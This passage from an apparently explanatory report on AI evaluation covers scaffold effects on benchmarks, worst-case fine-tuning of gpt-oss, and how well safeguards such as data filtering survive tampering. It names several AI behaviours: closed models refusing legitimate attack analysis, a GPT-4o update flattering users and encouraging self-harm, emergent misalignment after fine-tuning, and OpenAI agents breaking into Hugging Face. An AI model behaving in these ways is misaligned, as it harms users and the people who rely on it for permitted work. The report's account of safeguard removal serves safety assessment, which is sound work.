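The analysis also has a possible conflict of interest. Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, carried it out and reviewed it under the researchers' guidance, and one finding is that Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code, performed exceptionally well with Claude models. The code is public, so others can check the analysis.

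Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may benefit from training Claude inside Claude Code and adjusting the two together. If so, an outside evaluator using a generic scaffold would underestimate Claude more than they would underestimate a model whose developer hadn't done this.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. The score depends on whether a player completes the levels and on how few actions it needs compared with people.

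ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one harness and 99.9 per cent in another. The main difference was what each harness let the model retain.

The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes Astra selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it grows too long.

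OpenAI had complained about this kind of memory loss two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI said the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

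OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra show a similar effect:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

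The two headline scores come from different effort settings. At maximum effort in both, the gap between the harnesses is 35.9 points. Higher token use can't explain this gap, because the Provider Adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved in both harnesses. Each score comes from a single run, so chance may have contributed to odd results, such as Astra scoring higher in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort.

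The higher score is the better guide to how Astra performs on similar tasks in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, because OpenAI says it uses both settings there. A company that connects Astra to its own software and discards the reasoning after each step may get a result closer to the lower score.

The Standard score is more useful for comparing models. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published by The Next Web, describes how people, including the publication's own reporters, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent. Astra was much better than Sol, but the comparison exaggerated the improvement.

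A safety assessor should start from the higher score, because customers can turn on the same settings through OpenAI's API. Those settings also made the model cheaper to use in these runs. If this had been a test of a dangerous ability, an assessor with only the Standard result would have missed more than a third of what Astra could do. A scaffold might add even more than this benchmark can show, since a score of 99.9 per cent leaves almost no room for improvement.

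Scaffolds can also produce high scores that are weak evidence of the model's own ability. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-crafted harness, and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar game. The harness's designers had in effect solved part of the familiar game for the model. This objection applies much less to the Provider Adapter harness, whose memory features weren't designed for particular games.

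Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for building agents, says that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with the company's harness, compared with 30.16 per cent on the official leaderboard. This claim is harder to judge because the figure is the vendor's own. If independent testers confirmed the result on games the harness's designers had never seen, it would show that a scaffold can make up for a large difference between models.

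### From Naptime to Big Sleep

In security work, a tool can give a model information that it couldn't get by thinking longer. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, showed how much this could matter by revisiting CyberSecEval 2, a Meta benchmark on which language models had done badly. In the original test, the model was given a program's source code and had to provide an input that would break it, without first writing out any reasoning.

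Glazunov and Brand built a framework called Naptime, which let the model reason at length and take up to 16 steps per attempt. The model could look up parts of the code, run Python scripts and use a debugger to watch what the program did with each input. Naptime then checked automatically whether the attack had worked.

These scores are out of 1.00 and come from tasks where the model had to exploit a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets excess input overwrite a program's memory. Every model had 20 attempts in each set-up.

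| Model | Original prompt | Naptime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.02 | 0.99 |

From the results for the original prompt alone, GPT-4 Turbo would have seemed barely better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Gemini 1.5 Pro would have seemed almost useless. The improvement didn't come from the tools alone, since Naptime also let the models reason and correct their mistakes. But an attacker could combine these additions in the same way.

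Benchmark programs are short and always contain a flaw. Big Sleep, which Project Zero and Google DeepMind developed from Naptime, worked on real software. In an account of its first discovery, Google Project Zero (2024) describes how the agent, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, searched SQLite, a widely used database program:

1. The team gave the agent a recent change to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related flaws.
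2. The agent read the relevant code and ran a test, which failed because it needed a module that wasn't installed.
3. The agent read the error message, searched the code for a substitute and wrote a new test.
4. The new test crashed the program. SQLite used −1 as a special column number, and one function didn't handle it correctly.

SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached an official release. Without a way to run the program, Gemini could have suggested a flaw but couldn't have confirmed it. But the team didn't run the same search without the tools, so the case doesn't show exactly how much the tools added.

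The team thought that a fuzzer (a program that tries huge numbers of inputs until something breaks) built for the particular target would probably be at least as effective. But when the team tried a standard fuzzer, it failed to find this flaw in 150 hours of processor time.

In 2025, Google Cloud announced that Big Sleep had helped find another serious SQLite flaw, one that only attackers had known about and were about to use. This time Google had combined the agent with intelligence on attackers' activity. Few outside evaluators would have had that information, so this looks like an example of what Goemans and colleagues call asset gain.

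### Whether stronger models need scaffolds less

If scaffolds mainly make up for a model's weaknesses, they should matter less as models improve. But a stronger model might also make better use of its tools. One way to test this is to compare how much two models gain:

difference in gain = (strong model with scaffold − strong model without) − (weak model with scaffold − weak model without)

In the Naptime results, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.20 to 1.00, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose only from 0.19 to 0.21, so the stronger model gained 0.78 more. Glazunov and Brand explain that a model has to combine several tools correctly to benefit from Naptime, which smaller models couldn't do reliably. Davidson and colleagues also found that larger models often benefit more from additions.

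But part of the difference came from the prompt, which didn't include an instruction to find and exploit a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added one, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to 0.72. That cuts the difference in gain between the two Gemini models from 0.72 to 0.26. Given a clear task, the weaker model could use the tools much better than its first score suggested.

The results on ARC-AGI-3 are also ambiguous because which model gained more depends on whether gains are measured in points or percentages. Better memory added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score, almost tripling it, and 35.9 points to Astra's, an increase of about 57 per cent. The two models also played different sets of games, and Astra had almost reached the maximum score.

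Goemans and colleagues suggest that basic additions help less as models become more competent, while complex systems with many tools can help strong models more. Astra's behaviour fits this fairly well. When ARC Prize let it write and run code, Astra built its own maze solver, planners and models of each game, so nobody had to supply them, though it still needed somewhere to run the code.

Scaffolds that tell a model how to plan will probably become less important. Memory and access to other software should stay useful for longer, because even a very capable model can't recover reasoning that the scaffold has deleted or see how a program behaves without running it. Gundlach and colleagues also expect scaffolds to stay important or become more important, though they call this a personal view.

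To settle the matter, researchers would need to test several generations of models from the same developers in the same set of scaffolds. These could include a simple loop with a command line, the developer's own product, and a specialist scaffold that its builders had adjusted for each model. Every combination should have the same token budget and several runs on tasks the builders hadn't seen. The tasks would have to be hard enough that the best system still failed many of them. Researchers could then remove one part at a time, such as the debugger or the stored reasoning, to see which parts still matter.

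If the gap between the simple loop and the specialist scaffold grew with each generation, a model's score in a simple scaffold would become a steadily worse measure of what a skilled user could do with it. Developers could rely more on a simple test if the gap shrank.

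## What fine-tuning adds and which safeguards survive it

Scaffolds and tools leave a model's weights unchanged, but fine-tuning alters them. This can make a model more dangerous in two ways. The model may stop refusing requests that it was always able to answer, or it may become better at the task itself. Evaluators can separate these effects by testing three versions of the model:

loss of safeguards = score without refusals − score as released

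gain in capability = score after training on the task − score without refusals

Suppose a model solves 5 per cent of a set of dangerous tasks as released, 40 per cent once it no longer refuses, and 46 per cent after someone has also trained it on similar tasks. Of the 41-point rise, 35 points come from ability the model already had. The developer could have measured that ability before release by testing a version that didn't refuse. To measure the other 6 points, it would have to decide how much data, skill and computing time an attacker might have, and then carry out the training.

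### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a study of both effects in its open-weight model gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that developers of other open models had estimated possible harm by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests, although a determined attacker could change that version.

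The team imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a seven-figure budget in US dollars for computing time. The attacker could train gpt-oss a good deal further but couldn't build an equally good model from scratch. To simulate this, the team used OpenAI's own most effective reinforcement learning methods, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

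One version of gpt-oss refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. For biology, the team also trained the model to answer questions using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it in a coding environment on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and held back the professional-level ones for the final test.

They compared the results with those of three open-weight rivals (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and o3, a closed-weight OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, the lower of its framework's main thresholds. In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help beginners create known threats.

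| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge, practical know-how | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA, errors in laboratory instructions | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response, long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
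| TroubleshootingBench, faults in unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding a browser. On Gryphon Free Response, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts' score of about 20 per cent. The model stayed below expert level at finding errors in laboratory instructions, even after extra training on that task.

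Fine-tuning hardly helped in cybersecurity. The score on the professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored 0 unless the testers gave it hints. Gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Browsing turned up useful information only 4 per cent of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

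The team also estimated how far repeated attempts could make up for this:

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α allows for attempts that tend to fail for the same reason. If α is 1, this is the earlier formula for independent attempts. By this estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75 per cent on the professional challenges. Someone using their own computers to search public code for flaws might manage that many attempts, but making them on a live network would probably attract attention.

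### The case for releasing the model

OpenAI could not intervene effectively once people had downloaded gpt-oss, so it gave marginal risk more weight than in its earlier releases. The team concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but wouldn't significantly advance them. According to Wallace and colleagues, these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

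OpenAI compared its fine-tuned gpt-oss with other open models that it had not fine-tuned. The team acknowledges that this understates what the other models could do. It also makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it probably was, so it doesn't weaken the claim that the release added little risk. But it leaves the total risk from open models unknown. If the same training would have made Kimi K2 much more dangerous, that risk was already high before gpt-oss was released.

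The comparison with o3 is useful only if OpenAI judged o3 correctly, and the margin for error may have been small. OpenAI already treated another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 in the SecureBio tests, so the evidence that it was weaker than o3 comes mainly from OpenAI's own tests.

The team may also have trained the model too little. Wallace and colleagues say that their training sets were fairly small, that their scaffolds were simple, and that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. Cursor's training of Composer 2 was a much larger effort. Cursor says it used roughly three times as much computation as the base model had, and raised the CursorBench score by 25.3 points. The gpt-oss result applies to an attacker who adds a limited amount of training, and a company or a state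 could add far more.

The study's finding on marginal risk becomes more reassuring over time for this one model, because gpt-oss adds less to the overall risk each time someone releases a better open model. But the finding that gpt-oss is below High becomes less reliable, because people keep inventing better scaffolds and training methods and nobody can recall the released weights.

Developers should be careful about using the same reasoning for a new model. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small steps could take open models to High or Critical. If a new model clearly outperforms o3, comparing it with o3 can't show that it is below High.

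*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity in September 2026. If the estimated lag still holds, an open-weight model could match Astra between March and September 2027.

### Later tests of open-weight models

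Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of language models released between January and October 2025. Only gpt-oss came with a report on harmful fine-tuning. The developers of six families mentioned selecting training data for safety, and none mentioned training the model to resist tampering. Some may have done more than they reported.

By November 2026 at least one other developer had endorsed such tests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) comes from Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. It calls worst-case tests with harmful fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. It also recommends judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it, and setting capability thresholds lower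 than for closed-weight models.

Z.AI says it gave GLM-5.3 first to selected security partners for testing, then to more people, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The company doesn't specify whether those evaluations included fine-tuning.

In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the research organisation's work on AI and biotechnology, reports that the open models her team tested had capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was easy and cheap. She adds that getting information from a model is only one small step towards a biological attack, and that researchers can't easily test how much a model would help with the whole process.

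The attacker may not need to do any fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Evaluators estimating a beginner's resources should therefore include any altered model available online. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between protected and unprotected models grows with model size, so removing safeguards matters more as open models improve.

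### Fine-tuning with no harmful purpose

Customers can also weaken safeguards by accident, as Qi and colleagues showed in 2023. Both Casper and colleagues and Tse and colleagues still cite the result as a reason for concern. An insurer that tested only how well its fine-tuned model sorted letters wouldn't notice that the safeguards had weakened.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a wider change in behaviour, which they called emergent misalignment. After they fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user, the models also began to give hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples made clear that the user wanted insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class. The example shows that fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour far outside that task, although the training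 data in this case was not harmless. A company that fine-tunes a model should therefore repeat broad tests of the model's safeguards and tendencies.

A company may find a problem that it can't easily fix. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) concerns organisations that may deploy fine-tuned open models without repeating the original safety training. Repeating it can cost too much or delay the release, and the organisation may not know how someone else fine-tuned the model. The paper proposes a patch that uses the original model as a reference and needs no further training. It tests the patch with fixed benchmark prompts, so the results don't show how well it would work against someone who keeps adapting the prompts or has access to the weights.

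The original developer can't directly repair the altered versions either. If it finds a flaw in an open model, it can publish a better version, but everyone who built on the old one has to choose to switch.

### Which protections last

Enough data and training can undo every current defence against fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues therefore think the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning difficult enough to discourage it. The main defences differ in how much difficulty they add and how well researchers have tested them.

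| Protection | How long it lasts once the weights are public | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on what users ask and what the model answers | Anyone who runs the model can switch them off | Clear |
| Trained refusals, and "unlearning", which tries to make a finished model lose dangerous knowledge | Usually not long, even for methods meant to resist tampering | Many outside tests, mostly of fine-tuning alone |
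| Keeping dangerous material out of the training data | Longest so far in language models | Promising, but results depend on the subject and on how thorough the filtering is |
| Watermarks that help people trace copies of a model | Common changes to the model can make them undetectable | No standard test of realistic combinations of changes |

Inventors of tamper-resistant training methods often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. In tests by other researchers, the best result Casper and colleagues know of is resistance to around several hundred training steps. One step can use several examples, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the outside results are still less encouraging. Attackers can also alter a model in other ways, such as by merging it with another model or compressing it, and a defence that withstands one kind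 of change may fail against another.

Filtering the training data looks better because an attacker has to teach the model the missing knowledge instead of just restoring it. Casper and colleagues find that filtering works best when developers remove an entire scientific field. It works less well for narrow topics and for general tendencies such as toxic language. It may also be hard to apply to hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

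Filtering dangerous material out of training data has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biological data in gpt-oss's training, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model without that reduction. Thorough filtering can also remove useful material. One method that Casper and colleagues describe used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training, but it discarded many harmless documents.

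Even a model trained on well-filtered data can use information it is given later. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with no knowledge of biological threats answered questions about them well when it had a textbook or paper containing the answers. Filtering therefore gives less protection in a system with a search tool.

### Filtering in biology models

Researchers have also tested filtering in models trained on DNA or proteins instead of ordinary text. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval and used it on Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA. Evo 2's developers had left out of its training data viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The paper examined whether fine-tuning could restore what the developers had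 tried to keep out.

The researchers first measured perplexity (lower is better) on viral sequences. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on most of the species in a genus (a group of closely related species) and tested it on one species they had held back. In both cases, less than an hour of fine-tuning on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, brought the model's perplexity down to the level of harmless DNA from its original training.

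The model transferred much less of this knowledge between genera in the same family. In one family, longer training cut the average perplexity on the missing genus by about 20 per cent, but it remained higher than for harmless DNA. In another family, longer training made no significant difference. Withholding data on a single dangerous species would therefore probably do little, but withholding data on a whole genus might help more.

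The second test measured how well the model could predict the effects of mutations. Wei and colleagues compared its ranking of mutations with laboratory results, using a correlation from 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). Fine-tuning raised the average from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the score of ESM 2, a protein model whose developers hadn't filtered out these viruses. The fine-tuning took 28.9 hours of H100 time.

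The original Evo 2 contained some of the information before fine-tuning. The group trained a linear probe, a simple formula that makes predictions from a model's internal values, on a small set of laboratory results. The probe reached a correlation of 0.159 using the original Evo 2's values. Another probe predicted how deadly influenza strains were to mice, with a correlation of up to 0.46.

These findings are less dramatic when compared with those from an ordinary language model. For mutations, the probe did 52.8 per cent better with Evo 2 than with Llama 3.1, which was not trained to model DNA. This implies a correlation of about 0.10 for Llama, so the probe could achieve roughly two-thirds of Evo 2's result without a model of DNA. The probe had learned something from the laboratory results themselves, and only the remaining third is good evidence of information already in Evo 2.

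Wei and colleagues tested only one model and had data on deadliness only for influenza A. They don't claim that Evo 2 is a real-world threat. Scale AI, which took part in the research, says in its summary that the model's mutation predictions are far too unreliable for an attacker to depend on. The study shows that fine-tuning can cheaply undo part of the effect of filtering, but the restored ability is still weak.

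A newer AISI study covers more models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained versions of ESM-2 in a range of sizes, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and largely preserved their other abilities. It had a stronger effect on larger models. But fine-tuning on the missing protein families restored the lost performance, and the computing time cost only about $80 even for the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters.

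The same study notes that in language models, undoing thorough filtering takes orders of magnitude more computation than undoing protections added after training. This makes filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard Maiwald and colleagues know of, though not necessarily a strong one. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data could be the greater obstacle, but they say it is unclear how much of one.

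Some developers have cited data filtering to justify releasing their models' weights, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). For a specialised biology model, that argument is weak if the filtered-out data is public. A developer could check this before release by fine-tuning its filtered model on that data and reporting how much of the lost ability returns and what the fine-tuning cost.

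### Fine-tuning on the developer's own service

A developer that offers fine-tuning as a service can screen the customer's data and test the fine-tuned model, as OpenAI and Microsoft did, but it can do neither when someone fine-tunes downloaded weights.

These checks don't stop everything. Tse and colleagues note that customers can use fine-tuning services to override a hosted model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues list detecting disguised harmful training data as an open problem, and developers can't yet do it reliably. Testing the fine-tuned model is therefore more dependable than screening the data alone, as long as the tests cover both dangerous capabilities and refusals. OpenAI's checks did not cover both.

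If testing misses a problem, the developer of a hosted model can still withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't have withdrawn gpt-oss in this way, because people were downloading their own copies, more than 3 million times a month by the time Casper and colleagues wrote.

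A hosted model can also have several layers of protection, so one can fail without exposing users to the full risk. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes such a failure, though it did not involve fine-tuning by a customer. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests related to evading biosecurity screening. Earlier models had refused more often in similar tests. SecureBio reported the problem, and before the public release in November, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. With all its normal protections on, the model had refused such requests throughout testing.

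Keeping this control hinders people with legitimate reasons to do what the safeguards block. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the attack because they misclassified the work as hacking. The company used open-weight models instead.

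## Whether additions can be foreseen and what testing them costs

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before anyone has built the scaffolds and fine-tuned versions that will follow. It can test the additions that already exist but must forecast later ones, and how accurate the forecast can be depends on the kind of addition.

### From inference compute to restricted data

Goemans and colleagues consider forecasting most promising for inference compute, because researchers have found regular relationships between compute and performance. They consider the effects of scaffolds harder to extrapolate, and those of restricted data harder still. They also think it is currently difficult to base safety decisions on any of these forecasts.

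A developer can check a forecast about inference compute before release by predicting the result of a long run from shorter ones, then doing the long run. But even an accurate forecast applies only to the scaffold used in those runs, and more compute doesn't always help. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their runs.

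Developers hardly need to forecast standard tools such as command lines and web browsers. These exist on release day, so the developer can connect them to the model and test the result. It is harder to predict how well people will later combine them.

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues forecast in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* how well the best models of January 2026 would do on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They extended the trend in models' ratings, which come from users comparing pairs of answers, and then estimated the benchmark score that went with each rating. They predicted that the models would score 54 per cent with a simple scaffold of a command line, Python and a file editor, and 87 per cent with the best public scaffolds.

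On the Cybench hacking tasks, the two predictions were much closer, at 55 and 66 per cent. Pimpale and colleagues say this is probably because people had put far less work into scaffolds for Cybench. A forecast based on past gains therefore partly reflects how much work people have done so far, and it will probably be too low in any dangerous field where few people have published scaffolds.

The gap on SWE-bench Verified reflects large differences between existing scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent of the problems in the group's simple scaffold and 62.2 per cent in the best public one. Cases where outsiders beat the developer's published figure are harder to find, because the outsiders and the developer have to test the same model on the same tasks. One small example is GLM-5, which scored slightly higher in Cursor's harness than in its developer's report.

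Outside evaluators can miss even more. On CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce published research, the leaderboard's team found that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in a scaffold based on Claude Code than in the one the team had been using. Its score with the Claude Code scaffold was 95.5 per cent after the team corrected grading errors by hand.

Gains from a new scaffold also vary in ways that would be hard to predict. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) compares methods for improving an agent's scaffold. With one attempt per task, one of these methods, AHE, added 1.1 points to an agent's score on a banking benchmark and 18 points on another benchmark. With eight attempts, it added 11.4 points on the banking benchmark and 1.1 on the other benchmark.

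Even partial results from a new scaffold may not be enough to predict its full results well. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, predicted agents' scores on whole benchmarks from their results on some of the tasks. The best method reached an R² of 0.90 when only the agent was new, but 0.65 when the scaffold was new too. An R² of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means one no better than guessing the average.

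The partial tests still ranked about 90 per cent of pairs of agents correctly. This doesn't mean that models keep their order when the scaffold changes, and on GAIA they often didn't. A correct ranking is enough for a leaderboard, but whether a model has crossed a capability threshold depends on its score.

Developers can probably foresee fine-tuning only in part. They can do the training themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but they have to guess what data and budget others will have. With restricted data, they may have nothing to extrapolate from because the material is secret.

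### Cutting down 240 combinations

Suppose a developer wants to test 4 scaffolds, 5 sets of tools, 4 token budgets and 3 fine-tuned versions of its model:

4 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 240 combinations

A fifth scaffold would add another 60 combinations. Even without it, if the developer tried each of the 240 combinations five times on 50 hacking tasks, it would need 60,000 runs. At $115 per run, the earlier estimate for 50 million tokens with GPT-6.2 Astra, they would cost $6.9 million.

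The developer can test far fewer combinations. A long run shows what the model had achieved at each smaller budget, so the developer needs to test only the largest budget, which leaves 60 combinations. If it is worried about beginners who can reach the model only through a service without fine-tuning, it needs to test only one version of the model, which leaves 20. If three of the tool sets are smaller versions of the other two, it can drop them and test 8 combinations. These would take 2,000 runs and cost $230,000.

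Each cut to the testing could make testers miss something. The developer might add a fine-tuning service later, or an extra tool might distract the model. The effect of one addition can also depend on another. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), a study of coding agents on four scientific tasks, found that extra time helped only when the agent had enough information or a capable enough model. A tester who gave an agent more time but poor instructions might conclude that time made no difference, and never try it with better instructions.

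The list of attackers may also be incomplete. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A developer that hasn't thought of an attacker can't include that attacker's set-up among the eight.

Testing in stages can save more money. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, used the leaderboard's past results to simulate a method called successive halving. The tester tries every set-up on a few tasks, drops the worse half, spends more on the rest and repeats. With 16 set-ups, for example:

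| Round | Set-ups left | New tasks for each | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 3 | 48 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 48 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 48 |
| 4 | 2 | 24 | 48 |

This takes 192 runs, compared with 720 if all 16 set-ups attempted all 45 tasks.

On 48 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Srinivasan and Menzies spent 6.6 per cent of the cost of full testing to achieve an 80 per cent chance of choosing an affordable agent whose results were statistically indistinguishable from the best one's. The advantage shrank when the tester didn't know the cost of each task in advance or had to find the single best agent. A safety assessor usually faces both difficulties. The method could also eliminate, in the first round, a scaffold that would have done well on longer tasks.

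Small tests have another weakness, which is that they can't settle close comparisons. When two set-ups attempt the same tasks, only the tasks that one solves and the other fails help to tell them apart. If there are five such tasks and all favour the new scaffold, the probability of a result that one-sided between equally good set-ups is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25 per cent. With six tasks it is about 3.1 per cent, which is below the usual 5 per cent limit. For a test with n tasks, therefore:

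smallest gap the test can confirm = 6 ÷ n

The smallest gap that a test can confirm is 12.5 percentage points for 48 tasks and 2 points for 300, and tests often need a larger one. Srinivasan and Menzies found one agent that cost $34.16 to run and scored 14.6 points below the leader, which cost $170.78. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they couldn't confirm that the leader was better. A developer that tried a new scaffold on 48 tasks could easily fail to confirm a real gain of 10 points.

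### What the published prices mean

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article published on Hugging Face in April, collects many published costs. Its best-known figure, which also appears in a paper by Kapoor and colleagues, is about $40,000 for 21,730 agent runs across 9 models and 9 benchmarks. That is about $1.84 per run.

That price covered fairly limited testing. Ndzomga points out that the leaderboard used at most two scaffolds per benchmark and ran each combination of scaffold and model only once. The benchmarks also left out cybersecurity, where a typical AISI run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

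The article also gives a price of $2,829 for a single GAIA run, in which one agent attempts the whole benchmark. Ndzomga reports the same figure as the maximum, with a median of $140. The maximum also leaves out discounts for repeated input, which can be large. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated the cost of one SWE-bench run as $41.76, compared with the $489.29 published on the leaderboard.

A third figure, from a $22,000 set of tests by the Exgentic project, is a 33-fold difference in cost between agent configurations on identical tasks. The article attributes the difference mainly to the choice of scaffold. But some of it may come from the models and their prices, because *General Agent Evaluation*, the study behind the figure, combined five agents with three models on six benchmarks. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro 3, according to Exgentic's *Open Agent Leaderboard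 Data*.

Comparing scaffolds on the same model gives better evidence about their effects. The article reports that a GAIA run with OpenAI's o3 in the leaderboard's general scaffold cost $2,828 and scored 28.5 per cent. *o3 Medium (April 2025)*, a page of the leaderboard's results, lists the same model in a research scaffold at $136.39, with a score of 32.73 per cent. Discounts might explain part of this roughly 21-fold difference in cost, but the cheaper scaffold also scored slightly higher.

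A more expensive model doesn't guarantee a much better score either. On *GAIA Benchmark*, another page from the leaderboard, Claude Opus 4 scored 64.85 per cent for $665.89 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.24 per cent for $122.49 with the same scaffold.

Repeating every test eight times would raise the leaderboard's total cost from $40,000 to about $320,000, by the article's estimate. This is less than 1 per cent of the cost of training a frontier model, which the article puts at $50 million to $100 million. A large developer can afford it, but most university groups can't.

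Ndzomga proposes cutting costs by using only the tasks that 30 to 70 per cent of earlier agents solved. This reduces the number of tasks by 44 to 70 per cent and mostly preserves the ranking of agents. The method is much less suitable for a safety test, because it removes the tasks that almost no earlier agent could do, and a new dangerous ability might show up on those tasks first.

### When to test a released model again

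Goemans and colleagues want developers to watch for new methods and retest released models. They add that other organisations could help by monitoring how customers use the models and sharing information about attackers.

They don't say how large an improvement should lead to a new test. The developer's safety margin suggests one rule. If a developer left 10 points for later gains and someone publishes a scaffold that adds 10 points on similar tasks, the margin may be gone. Other discoveries could also justify a retest:

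| Discovery | Who might notice it | What a developer can change with closed weights | What a developer can change with open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much better public scaffold | Developers and evaluators who follow benchmarks | Filters and access to the model | Future releases |
| A fall in price that makes long runs affordable to more attackers | Anyone who tracks the price of computing | Limits on long runs | Limits on its own service, but not on other people's machines |
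| A cheaper way to fine-tune the model for harmful tasks | Researchers, and sites where people share models | Its fine-tuning service | Future releases |
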